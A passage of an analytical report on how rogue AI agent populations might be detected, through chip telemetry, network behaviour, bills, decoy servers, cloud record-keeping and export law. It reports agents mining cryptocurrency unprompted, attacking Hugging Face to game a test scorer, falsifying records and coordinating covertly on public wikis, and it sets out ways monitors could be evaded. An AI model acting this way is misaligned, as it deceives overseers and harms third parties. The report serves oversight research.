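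The rate of false alarms over time also matters. One false alarm in 8.8 hours seems infrequent for a monitor watching a single chip, but if each of the 2 million servers had one such monitor, together they would raise about 227,000 false alarms an hour.

### What repeated observation adds

An operator could investigate a server only after it fails three separate checks, each with a detection rate of 95 percent and a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. If the errors are independent, a rogue server would fail all three checks 86 percent of the time, and an honest server would do so once in a million. The operator would then investigate about 536 rogue servers and only two honest ones.

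In practice, the errors are unlikely to be independent, because an honest server with an unusual job will look unusual at every check. If 0.1 percent of honest servers run work that always triggers the monitor, about 2,000 of them will fail all three checks, and only 21 percent of the servers still flagged will be rogue. Further checks would not remove them. The operator would have to find out what those servers were doing and adjust the monitor to accept it, but the monitor would then also accept rogue work that looked the same.

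Repeated observation can also make a weak signal useful. Suppose a monitor flags 1 percent of five-minute readings from honest servers and 2 percent from rogue ones. After 1,600 readings, or about five and a half days, an honest server would have about 16 flags and a rogue server about 32. If the readings were independent, chance would normally shift the honest total by only about four. But in a fleet of 2 million, around 500 honest servers would still reach 32 flags by chance, so the operator would need to watch for longer before acting.

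Kimpson and colleagues tested this for training by simulating 200 runs, each a day long, under the disguise that hid the most from their detector. It hid 73 percent of the training in a single five-minute reading. They combined the evidence from successive readings and set a threshold to keep the chance of a false alarm at 0.1 percent over the whole observation period. The detector caught 44 percent of the runs within an hour, 75 percent within six hours and 87 percent within a day. It raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a main training run.

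The other 13 percent of runs went undetected all day. In 25 of the 200 runs, the evidence did not build up over time, so this method would not have caught them however long the monitoring continued. In the hardest cases, the detector flagged the training barely more often than it flagged honest work. Kimpson and colleagues also warn that false alarms at a real data centre could persist for weeks, which would make the combined evidence less reliable than in their simulation.

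Rogue inference could resemble those 25 runs. If a population uses the same model in the same way as customers do, a monitor will flag its servers at the same rate as theirs, and taking readings for a year instead of a day won't help tell them apart. The operator would also have to link the readings to jobs or accounts, because each server's work changes constantly. If a server batches rogue requests with customers' requests, the operator can't do this, because the sensor measures the current for the whole batch.

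## How unsanctioned AI activity was noticed in 2026

In the best-documented cases of unsanctioned AI activity, the first warning came from a firewall, a website moderator, a company's intrusion alarms or a decoy server. No account mentions anyone noticing missing chips or unusual power readings. These cases support the view that rogue AIs are more likely to be detected through their conduct, network traffic or bills than through their use of computing.

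Behavior has an advantage as evidence because an operator can check it against a rule. A server reserved for training has no reason to contact a cryptocurrency network, and an agent allowed only to read web pages should not write to them. A single violation can raise an alarm, no matter how many other chips are running legitimate workloads.

In three of the cases, AI agents did things nobody had asked them to do. In others, criminals directed the agents. The criminal cases provide little evidence about whether AIs will go rogue, but they show what victims notice.

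### Cryptocurrency mining on training chips

The earliest case involved ROME, an AI agent that Alibaba trained to write and run code. Its developers described the case in *Let It Flow*, which first appeared in December 2025, so the case probably predates the others by several months.

Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the servers where ROME, an AI agent, was being trained with reinforcement learning. The violations included attempts to probe the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The developers first suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker, but the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs. When the developers compared the alert times with their training records, they found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code.

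The agent had used some of the chips to mine cryptocurrency and had opened a remote connection to an outside computer. It had not been prompted to do either, and neither helped with its tasks. *Let It Flow* does not report how many chips the agent used for mining or how long the mining lasted.

Of the three cases in which agents acted without being asked, this is the only one in which an agent is known to have diverted AI chips from their assigned work. A sensor might well have caught the diversion, since Kimpson's monitor almost always flagged undeclared work unrelated to AI. The diversion also slowed training and raised costs, but the developers write that they were first alerted by security monitoring rather than by the training curves, the graphs of a model's learning progress.

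Cryptocurrency mining is unusually easy to detect on a network because mining software has to fetch work from other computers and send back results. A rogue AI copy that spent most of its time reasoning would send much less traffic, and a firewall might have nothing to flag.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI used a set of tasks called ExploitGym to test how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate them from one another and from the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an internal server between 8 and 13 July. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

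OpenAI had unintentionally given many of these agents impossible tasks. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, so they could trick it into passing them.

The agents ran on computing that OpenAI had assigned to them for an evaluation it had ordered, so no chips were missing, and a complete inventory of chip-hours would have listed their work as legitimate. Their share of OpenAI's computing would also have been small. At the worked example's rates, 1,200 copies would need 60 H100s, or about 640 if the model were as large as the one in Wijk's 2024 calculation. Even 640 would be only 0.04 percent of the 1.7 million H100-equivalents that OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

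Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. The agents entered its production systems on 11 July, and the company cut off their access on 13 July, according to Dubach's summary of its timeline. SecurityBrief UK reports that Hugging Face was using a language model to sort important security signals from routine ones, and that several signals together revealed the intrusion. AI agents then helped the company reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the whole attack to an autonomous AI system. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) notes that the company did not know which model was behind it.

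OpenAI had already received several warnings, which OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes:

- **26 May:** Around this date, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
- **27 June:** A security tool detected a scan of the internal network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation and found the agents' message board, but the staff on call advised that the evaluation did not have to stop.
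- **4–5 July:** Heavy agent activity made the server that held the messages unavailable. Responders discovered that somebody had gained administrator access and took the server offline. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.
- **19 July:** A security tool flagged unusual requests involving identities and access rights. The next day, OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face.

All four warnings came from behavior or traffic. The outage came closest to a warning from resource use, but the overloaded server distributed software packages and did not run the models.

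OpenAI's biggest failure was its response to the warnings. Its report says that in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand that the agents were communicating or why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) likewise describes warning signs that the company missed or did not act on. In the 2024 exchange, Segerie had worried that people might detect rogue AIs without trying to stop them. In this case, some staff saw the activity but apparently took it for a side effect of a security test.

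The two companies connected their investigations by comparing traces. OpenAI found Hugging Face login credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. In its own investigation, it had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account.

The clean-up also showed how easily an owner can miss a small deployment when searching its own systems. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported that every workload using the family of models behind the attack was shut down. On 29 July they shut down another version from that family after finding it still running with little traffic. Nothing suggests that this version was hiding. OpenAI knew which models it was looking for and controlled the systems they ran on, yet it took up to six more days to find them all.

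The agents' records were mostly reliable, but Wijk and colleagues found small-scale falsified actions in about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated. In the cases they saw, the agents' written reasoning showed an intent to fool the automated scorer, not people. Such records helped to explain both this case and ROME's, but an operator could rely on them less if agents wanted to mislead investigators.

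### Messages on public websites

Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI agents had also turned DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers, into a message board (Seetharaman and Satter, *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*). The agents used it to share answers to test questions, ways around OpenAI's restrictions and ideas for hiding what they were doing.

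The agents first managed to edit the site on 24 May, according to tbreak. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that they posted 18,000 messages over six weeks under 3,700 names. The number of agents could be higher or lower than 3,700, since one agent could use several names and several agents could share one.

The site's moderator noticed the messages on 2 June but took them for spam, according to Business Today (2026). By mid-June the site was receiving thousands of edits a week. The moderator spent evenings over six weeks deleting pages one by one, while the agents created new ones to continue their exchange.

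Outsiders first identified the authors as AI agents in late August. Sydney Von Arx, who heads the AI safety organisation Nightingale, and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd found the site while searching the internet for unauthorised agent activity. They recognised the agents by their speed and their focus on technical questions like those AI companies use in tests. About half the accounts had names suggesting a link to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". According to server logs, much of the activity came from Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses. The logs record where the agents' web requests came from, but not necessarily which chips ran the model.

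Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the agents' activity stopped abruptly after visits to the site from addresses linked to OpenAI. The researchers inferred that employees had discovered the agents and shut them down. OpenAI later confirmed the incident but did not say when it had learned of it.

Writing the messages took very little computing. If each of the 18,000 messages had 500 tokens, one H100 could have written them all in two and a half hours at the worked example's rate. If the agents produced 100 tokens of reasoning for every token they posted, the same chip would have needed about ten days. Either amount would be too small to register on a data centre's power meter, but the moderator spent tens of hours deleting the messages.

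Once the researchers had published the agents' names and messages, other people could search for the same traces elsewhere. In *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, Satter and Seetharaman describe how six sets of investigators matched user names, identical strings of data and questions on the same obscure subjects, such as cancer rates in Iowa. Fortune (2026) reports that agents had requested one Vanderbilt University page tens of thousands of times, and anyone could see those requests in the university's public statistics. Agents had made only about 30 edits in three months to a chemistry teacher's wiki, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary spam without knowing what to look for.

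Many of these later findings are less certain. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* describes volunteers who traced likely agent activity to at least 14 sites but often found only a few posts. They could not connect most of the new sites to any company.

### Agents working for criminals

The cybersecurity company Symantec discovered a different kind of campaign with a honeypot, a decoy that looked like a poorly protected AI service and was meant to attract attackers. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* reports that in the summer of 2026 an attacking agent sent the decoy its own complete instructions. They allowed the agent to take up to 100,000 steps without human approval, in a mode called "Skynet". The agent's job was to find exposed AI systems, steal login credentials and install mining software.

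The victims supplied the hardware and paid for the tokens. Symantec noted that the agent's tools for finding more leaked keys and open services could let each break-in provide the resources for the next. This is close to the growth Segerie feared, except that the agent would not have to earn money to rent hardware.

The campaign's size is unknown. Symantec counted more than 127,000 requests to the decoy from tens of thousands of internet addresses, but those figures cover all traffic to the decoy, not only Skynet's. Symantec's report gives no number of victims.

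Similar activity appeared on other decoy servers. Between March and May 2026, Zenity Labs saw three separate operators use its decoys to run the models behind their hacking tools. Sysdig, a security company, saw an attacker do the same in June. Sysdig also cites a count of about 175,000 exposed servers running Ollama, a program that lets people run open-weight models on their own machines. Many of these machines may be too weak to run a large model, but attackers can use them for free.

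Decoys work best against an attacker that tries many targets. Suppose that researchers place 100 decoys among the 175,000 exposed servers and that an agent picks its targets at random. The chance that it contacts at least one decoy is:

1 − (1 − 100 ÷ 175,100)^n

where *n* is the number of servers it contacts. For 1,000 servers the chance is 44 percent, and for 5,000 it is 94 percent. For 15 servers it is less than 1 percent. A population that spread widely would therefore risk exposure long before its computing was noticeable, while one that settled on a few machines could easily miss every decoy. Decoys also reveal nothing about agents that stay inside a developer's systems or buy inference as customers.

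### Covert customers and unexpected bills

In February 2026, Anthropic described large-scale covert use of its models through fraudulent accounts, the closest known parallel to coordinated inference hidden among customers. This was not a rogue AI population, but it posed the same problem for anyone counting chips, because the requests ran on chips that were supposed to be serving customers and would have left no unexplained computing to find.

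Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, has seen attackers building tools to automate this kind of access. The tools include automated registration systems and relays designed to get around the safeguards and billing limits of commercial AI services, according to Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*.

A rogue AI population that used many accounts would be hard to detect from the usage of any one account. If the 300 copies in the earlier example spread their requests over 1,000 accounts, each account would use less than a thousandth as many tokens as Fireworks AI's average customer. A company would have to link the accounts, for example by their payment details, internet addresses or the timing of their requests.

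Mandiant's report also includes a case with no attacker. A business's accounting agent got stuck in a loop and made more than 15,000 requests in under an hour, costing about $50,000. Help Net Security does not report who noticed. The loop also disrupted the company's transactions, so someone may have complained before anyone looked at the bill.

That agent was spending $50,000 an hour, six to eight times the cost of renting the 5,000 chips that 100,000 rogue copies would need at 2025 prices. The 15 chips for 300 copies would cost $20 to $24 an hour, or $14,000 to $17,000 a month. A small business would probably notice such a charge, but a company that spends millions on AI could easily overlook it. Bills are therefore most useful for detection when the account holder knows how much to expect. They are little help when the rogue population pays for its own computing, because there is no real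 account holder to dispute the charge.

### How the signals compare

| Case | Who directed the agents | Scale | Where the agents ran | Duration | First known notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | Nobody asked for the mining | Number of chips unknown | Alibaba's training servers | Intermittent, over several training runs | Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged traffic |
| Attack on Hugging Face | Nobody asked for the attack | 1,200 agents exchanging messages, 700 attacking | Computing assigned by OpenAI | 8–13 July for the messages studied; 11–13 July inside Hugging Face's production systems | OpenAI's staff saw precursors from May; Hugging Face's security monitoring caught the attack |
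| German wiki | Nobody asked for the messages | 18,000 messages under 3,700 names | Much of the traffic came from Microsoft's cloud | About six weeks | The site's moderator saw what looked like spam |
| Skynet | Criminals | Number of victims unknown | Victims' machines and AI services | Seen in summer 2026 | Symantec's decoy received the agent's instructions |
| Accounting agent | A business, but the agent malfunctioned | 15,000 requests, $50,000 | Cloud services | Under an hour | Not reported |

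In all four cases where the source of the first known warning is clear, it was the AI's conduct or traffic. There is much less evidence that bills exposed unsanctioned activity. Only the accounting agent is known for its bill, and something else may have alerted people even in that case.

None of the published accounts, however, mentions a power sensor or a system that matched every chip-hour to a declared job, so the cases are not evidence that such monitoring would have failed. It might have caught ROME's mining, but it would probably have missed the OpenAI agents, since they were doing inference on computing assigned for inference.

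People also found it easier to notice a problem than to understand it. The developers of ROME suspected an outside attacker, Hugging Face did not know whose model had attacked it, and the wiki's moderator saw spam. The explanations came from records that linked actions to agents, such as training logs, login credentials, user names and server addresses. The records that compute accounting would preserve could therefore be more useful for investigating a rogue population than for discovering it.

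The agents in these cases wrote on other people's websites, scanned networks, stole credentials or contacted strangers' servers. A rogue population that spent its first months doing paid work would do none of those things, and its traffic could look like that of any other business using AI.

### Proposed warning signs

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes watching for rogue behaviour with a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of threats. An agency first lists the signs that a threat would produce and then looks for documented instances of them. The institute, a policy research organisation, suggests seven signs:

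- **Scheming:** secretly pursuing goals that conflict with those of the people in charge.
- **Manipulation:** exploiting people, or coordinating with other AIs in ways that get around human control.
- **Deception:** creating false beliefs by misstating or omitting important information.
- **Self-preservation:** acting to avoid shutdown, correction or replacement.
- **Unauthorised resource acquisition:** obtaining access, permissions, human help or other outside resources beyond what the AI may use.
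- **Goal misgeneralisation:** competently pursuing the wrong goal in a new situation after appearing to pursue the right one in training.
- **Drift:** gradually losing its intended behaviour over successive periods of use.

All but the fifth are only about conduct, and even the fifth does not specify how much computing should cause concern. The fifth also fits ROME imperfectly, because the agent misused chips that its developers had provided.

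The institute combines the signs into warning levels. Level 0 is normal operation. At level 1, the signs appear only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in systems in use, or several research findings that point to the same sign. Level 3 covers a consistent pattern of incidents across different uses. Level 4 involves widespread incidents, three or more signs in one case, evidence of deliberate concealment, and measurable harm. At level 5, people can no longer correct the AI, and the harm is large.

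The July attack on Hugging Face is hard to place on this scale. The agents were taking part in a controlled test, which points to level 1. But they coordinated without permission, falsified parts of their records, took credentials and broke into another company's working systems. That meets several of the conditions for level 4, although one attack hardly counts as "widespread". The scale treats tests and real use as separate, but this attack began in a test and ended in systems that were in real use. A company that rated it by where it started could report a much lower level than one that rated it by the damage.

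The signs are a useful checklist for people who already have records of an agent's behaviour. An operator looking for unauthorised coordination would have had reason to stop the ExploitGym evaluation on 27 June, when responders found the message board. However, the warning levels rise only when people document incidents, so the warning stays at zero for a population that nobody has noticed.

### Cases that nobody noticed

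Somebody noticed every case here, so the cases are a poor guide to how often detection succeeds. None involved a population trying to stay hidden for a long time. Some of the wiki agents discussed concealment, but on public pages and under names that pointed to their developer. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had tried to fool a scoring program, and Skynet sent its instructions to a stranger's server.

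The absence of quieter cases proves little about how many hidden populations exist. If each one has a 50 percent chance of being noticed within a year, and nobody notices any, there are probably no more than four, at the 95 percent confidence level. If the chance is 1 percent, there could be almost 300. The actual chance is unknown, and the noisy cases do not help to estimate it.

The search for more of the agents' websites has a similar problem. Andrew Yoon, of the non-profit organisation CivAI, told Reuters that he had found 18 previously undisclosed sites, and Von Arx's group had found 23. If the two searches were independent, the total could be estimated as:

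total sites = 18 × 23 ÷ sites found by both

The estimated total would be about 35 if 12 sites were in common and 69 if six were. Satter and Seetharaman report the counts but not the overlap. Most of the investigators identified the same core set, and many looked for the same strings and names, so the overlap is probably larger than chance would produce, which would make the estimate too low. Their methods would also miss agents that left no public text or used different names. Von Arx told Reuters, "We have no idea how much is out there."

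Some cases may be known only to the companies involved. Reuters' sources said OpenAI officials had known about the German wiki for weeks before the story appeared. According to Nolan, no US law required OpenAI to disclose it. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the most severe within two. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report about the wiki but would not say when.

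Outside investigators also depend on the companies for access. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and focused mostly on 7 to 13 July, so they did not examine the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. They were not paid and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They say their report notes any removal that was important to their conclusions. Nolan quotes critics who wanted a longer investigation by people who did not need to preserve a relationship with the company.

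An operator could learn which kinds of rogue agents it tends to miss by planting harmless test agents and counting how many its staff find. Some should be noisy, scanning the network or sending unusual traffic, and others should be quiet, doing ordinary-looking work under a plausible job name. If the staff found 18 of 20 noisy agents but only one of 20 quiet ones, the operator would know that an absence of alarms was very weak evidence that no quiet agents were running.

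## How much of the world's compute could be watched, and at what cost

A company can plant test agents only in its own systems, and a firewall protects only the network it sits on. So how much of the world's computing could be watched this way depends on how many companies would have to take part. If computing is counted by who owns it, five companies would cover most of it.

The five are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Their combined share of the world's AI computing capacity rose from 63 percent in early 2024 to 71 percent at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Since 16 million H100-equivalents were probably operating at that time, the other 29 percent comes to about 4.6 million, more than 900 times what the 100,000 copies in the worked example would need.

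Owners other than the five companies hold a shrinking share of the world's chips, but the number they hold is growing. The world's stock roughly tripled during 2025. Even if these other owners had still held 37 percent of it at the start of the year, their holdings would have risen from about 2.5 million H100-equivalents to 5.8 million.

### Owning, renting and using

The use of AI chips is less concentrated than their ownership. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 percent of the operating fleet at the end of 2025, and that the leading AI labs inside Google and Meta used perhaps another 15 percent. The five best-resourced developers therefore probably used less than half of the fleet. The paper describes the figures for Google's and Meta's labs as especially uncertain, because developers rarely disclose which chips they have.

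The two counts differ because a company that owns chips often lets others use them. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute, but about half of its capacity went to its cloud business, which rents chips to other companies and sells Google's own models. The rest served its AI lab (Google DeepMind) and internal uses such as recommendation systems. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their chips.

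At Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana, the evidence of what the chips are used for is divided among Amazon, Anthropic and Anthropic's customers. At the end of 2025 the campus held Amazon chips equivalent to about 500,000 H100s, and Anthropic was using them. Suppose a law firm pays Anthropic to summarise contracts with a model running there. Amazon can see how busy the servers are and what Anthropic owes. Anthropic can see the law firm's account and, if its privacy rules allow, the contracts. Only the law firm knows whether one of its employees asked for the work.

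| Party | What it can usually see | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud company that owns the chips | Power, telemetry, volume of traffic, the tenant's bill | Which of the tenant's customers ordered the work |
| AI developer that rents them | Jobs, accounts, prompts and outputs | Whether a person is behind an account |
| The developer's customer | Its own requests and bill | Anyone else's |
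| Electricity supplier | The building's total consumption | What the chips are doing |

A rogue copy working through the law firm's account could look normal to everyone except the law firm. An agreement with Amazon alone would be enough to monitor the chips, but it would not reveal the copy.

Fewer companies may soon hold the job records and customer accounts that could serve as evidence of rogue AI computing. In a deliberately simple illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 percent of the world's compute and quadruple their capacity every year while the world's total triples. Their combined share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80 percent within five. The two companies would then hold those records for most AI work, though Epoch AI doubts that the industry could keep building fast enough to sustain such growth.

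Coverage also helps less if a population can choose where to run. If monitors covered 71 percent of chips and caught 95 percent of the rogue populations there, they would catch 67 percent of populations that settled at random, but none that chose the unmonitored chips. A population that began inside a developer's systems would have less choice, since it would first have to get a copy of the model out.

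### What lies outside easy reach

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how far an international agreement could account for every AI chip. It starts from Epoch AI's data, in which 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents have a named owner. Of the remaining 4.5 million, Chinese owners hold 1.12 million, and a mix of smaller companies and unknown buyers holds 3.36 million. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of this remainder, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

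At the worked example's rate of 20 copies per chip, a million H100-equivalents could run 20 million copies. Those chips are probably scattered among many owners, most of whom have nothing to hide. The figure is an upper limit on hidden computing and is not evidence that any exists.

Even a known owner does not have to say where its chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had located buildings holding 15 percent of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's newer list of large sites covers about a quarter, but the locations of most chips are still unpublished.

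Smaller clouds can see as much about their customers as Amazon can, but a government would have to deal with many more of them. On a private cluster, the owner may be the only one with records. If the owner runs an open-weight model there, no AI developer sees the requests either. Koopmanschap and Barten leave out gaming cards and ordinary processors, although some small models can run on them.

An American regulator also has no legal power to make a Chinese cloud provider hand over its customer list. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) warns that strict oversight in one country could drive AI work to countries with looser rules.

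Governments also miss activity in places they could easily reach. Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government, used Amazon's cloud to access Nvidia chips that American export rules barred it from buying. Amazon may have known who its customer was, but according to *Closing the Remote Access Loop* in Issues in Science and Technology, this became public only because Reuters journalists searched Chinese procurement documents.

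### Finding hidden data centres

Purchase records are the most promising way to find undeclared chips. Scher and colleagues argue that even secret government projects will probably have bought their chips through traceable channels. Chip production is also easy to track because so few companies are involved. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced AI chips, and three firms make the special memory they need.

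An agreement could use this to track every new chip from the factory to the data centre. If the world's stock grew 2.6-fold a year, the untracked older chips would make up 38 percent of the total after one year and 15 percent after two. Tracking would limit the hidden stock but wouldn't reveal where it was. The number of older chips would fall only as they wore out, and more efficient models would let each one run more copies of an AI.

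Satellites can find the largest sites. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers. It can fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, and only 3 percent of American commercial buildings up to nine times that size have a cooling tower, so the equipment stands out. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital or hotel. One with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

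Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test of a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. The test was small and run by an independent researcher, and intelligence agencies may do better. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) says that satellite images probably cannot distinguish an AI data centre from any other kind. Thermal images could help show whether a site is in use, because constantly running chips may keep a building at a steady temperature day and night.

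Electricity records have a similar limit. A steady load of 10 megawatts stands out to a utility, but aluminium smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have steady loads too. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. At the lower threshold, anyone searching for a hidden site would also have to distinguish it from millions of ordinary businesses.

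The 100,000 rogue copies in the worked example could run in a building too small for satellites to find reliably. Their 5,000 chips would draw about 5 megawatts by Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, or 7 by Epoch AI's. The 300 copies on two servers would leave no sign visible from outside. Koopmanschap and Barten also concede that nobody can rule out hidden facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if their owners actively conceal them.

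Inspectors could determine whether a particular building contains racks of servers, since these are easy to recognize. But someone would first have to choose which building to inspect, and inspectors could not tell who was using the chips just by confirming that the expected number were there.

### Cloud companies as record keepers and verifiers

Heim and colleagues propose giving much of this work to companies that already watch their chips for commercial reasons. Banks keep records of their customers and report suspicious payments, and airlines check passengers' identities. Heim and colleagues argue that cloud companies could play a similar part between AI firms and governments, in four roles:

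- **Securing** models and data against theft.
- **Keeping records** of who used how much computing.
- **Verifying** customers' identities and some facts about their work.
- **Enforcing** rules by restricting or cutting off access.

They think the clouds could do most of this with information they already have. Billing records show how many chips a customer rented and for how long. Basic technical data can show whether the customer was probably training a large model or running inference, and how much computing it used. More detailed facts, such as which data went into a model or whether the developer ran a particular safety test, would require access to the customer's code and data.

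The records would be most useful after an incident. When OpenAI's agents filled a German wiki with messages, for example, the site's logs showed internet addresses belonging to Microsoft's cloud, but not which customer was using them. A cloud provider that had linked its addresses to verified customers could have told investigators who was renting the servers.

Cloud providers could take enforcement action directly against a rogue population. Heim and colleagues mention an AI system that spreads from computer to computer like a worm as one case in which a provider might step in. But the provider would have to recognise the system first.

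Heim and colleagues' proposal also concentrates on large customers, whose workloads cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. That range would barely include the worked example's 5,000 chips, at $57 million to $70 million a year, and would leave out the 300 copies, whose two servers would cost about $200,000. A population that bought tokens instead of renting servers would mostly escape the proposal too, because it excludes services that sell access to a ready-made model. Heim and colleagues note, however, that similar duties could help there.

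A population might try to stay below such a limit by splitting its work among accounts. Seferis and Fist conclude that cloud providers could probably detect AI developers who divide their work to avoid regulation. That conclusion would not apply to a population that needs only two servers, because it would have no reason to split its work.

### What the law requires

American cloud companies have no binding duty to verify who their customers are or to tell the government, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington research organisation. CNAS thinks the companies probably collect some of this information anyway, especially about large customers. So the record keeping that Heim and colleagues proposed in 2024 was still mostly voluntary in June 2026.

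The United States was preparing to require more. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI called for cloud providers to identify their foreign customers and report any that trained highly capable models. Allison and Triolo (2024), in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, expected final rules by the end of that year, but no binding duty followed, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Even the planned rules would have done little against a rogue population, because they covered only foreign customers and required reports only on training.

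A narrower rule did take effect on 19 November 2026. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department requires a licence for certain chip shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China and some other countries. An operator may also need a licence before using its existing chips for that purpose. The rule gives some overseas operators a reason to learn where their largest customers are based.

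Several stronger measures were still proposals in early December 2026. The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department control remote access to restricted technology (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January, when the department did not regard renting out cloud computing as an export (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). Carnegie Endowment (2026) explains that the act would not itself impose checks. If the department then wrote rules under its new powers, cloud providers would have to verify that their buyers and end users were either unrestricted or licensed.

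Three other bills are part of negotiations over the annual defence bill. The Chip Security Act is meant to stop smuggling, the AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more say over exports of advanced chips, and the Match Act would press allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that the last lawmaker whose approval the bills needed had agreed to include them. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

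The Chip Security Act comes closest to a register of chip locations. An August 2025 amendment, published by the House Rules Committee (2025), would have required covered chips to have a way to verify their location before they could be exported, starting within a year of the law passing. An earlier text, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), would have accepted regular on-site audits, certificates from an American company controlling the chips, or a "ping" check.

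In a ping check, a trusted server sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the signal has to go there and back, so:

greatest possible distance = 100 kilometres × reply time in milliseconds

A chip that replies within 5 milliseconds must be within 500 kilometres of the server that contacts it. That may be enough to establish which country the chip is in, provided nobody has tampered with it. Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips are secure enough to rule out tampering. Even a perfect location check would not detect a rogue population that had hijacked a server in Virginia, because the server would not have moved.

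The American measures all concern China's access to chips. None requires cloud providers to look for AI agents that nobody controls, and a rogue AI population using a legitimate American business's account would satisfy all of them. Requiring providers to verify end users might expose a false identity, but it would not show that a real one was being misused.

The European Union's AI Act puts its duties mainly on those who develop, sell or use AI systems, not on cloud providers just for renting out chips. Developers must notify the European Commission when the training of a general-purpose model passes 10²⁵ operations, and they must also report serious incidents. Heim and colleagues complained in 2024, before the act was final, that it had no practical arrangements for spot checks. They also listed China among the governments trying to impose reporting requirements on AI firms and compute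 providers.

### Privacy and what telemetry cannot show

Prompts and outputs would be the most revealing evidence, but they include medical questions, legal advice and business plans. Cloud providers often promise not to look at them, and some use encryption that prevents it. Reading everything to find a rogue AI population that might not exist would break those promises to all customers.

Rahman and Tajdari's telemetry offers a way around this, because it records the physical effects of a calculation without needing access to the model's parameters or data. Operators already collect such readings, so a regulator could ask for a summary of them rather than for anyone's conversations. The readings would still reveal some commercial information, such as how busy a company's servers are, but far less than the conversations would.

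Telemetry protects privacy, but it cannot show who ordered the work, what it was for, or whether a person was involved. Finding a rogue AI population that pays for its compute requires looking at identities, payments or content, which means giving up some of the privacy that makes telemetry attractive.

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts searches by the government but generally not by private companies. *Compute Monitoring*, an article in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, argues that courts may treat a cloud provider as an agent of the government if it has no purpose of its own for monitoring customers' data. A provider looking for thieves on its own servers clearly has such a purpose. Monitoring would be easier to challenge if the provider read paying customers' requests only because a regulator told it to. According to the article, encryption can also strengthen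 a customer's claim to privacy, while the third-party doctrine, under which people lose some protection for information they hand to a company, may weaken it.

### False accusations, expense and power

A false alarm by a cloud company can do more harm than one by a researcher's detector, because the company can cut the customer off. If a company with 10,000 customers, about as many as Fireworks AI has, screened every account once with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, it would wrongly flag about 100 of them. If it suspended those accounts while it investigated, a hospital or a software company could lose a service it relied on, and customers with unusual work would be the most likely to suffer. Asking the account holder first would be cheaper and fairer, but it would also warn a rogue AI population that controlled the account.

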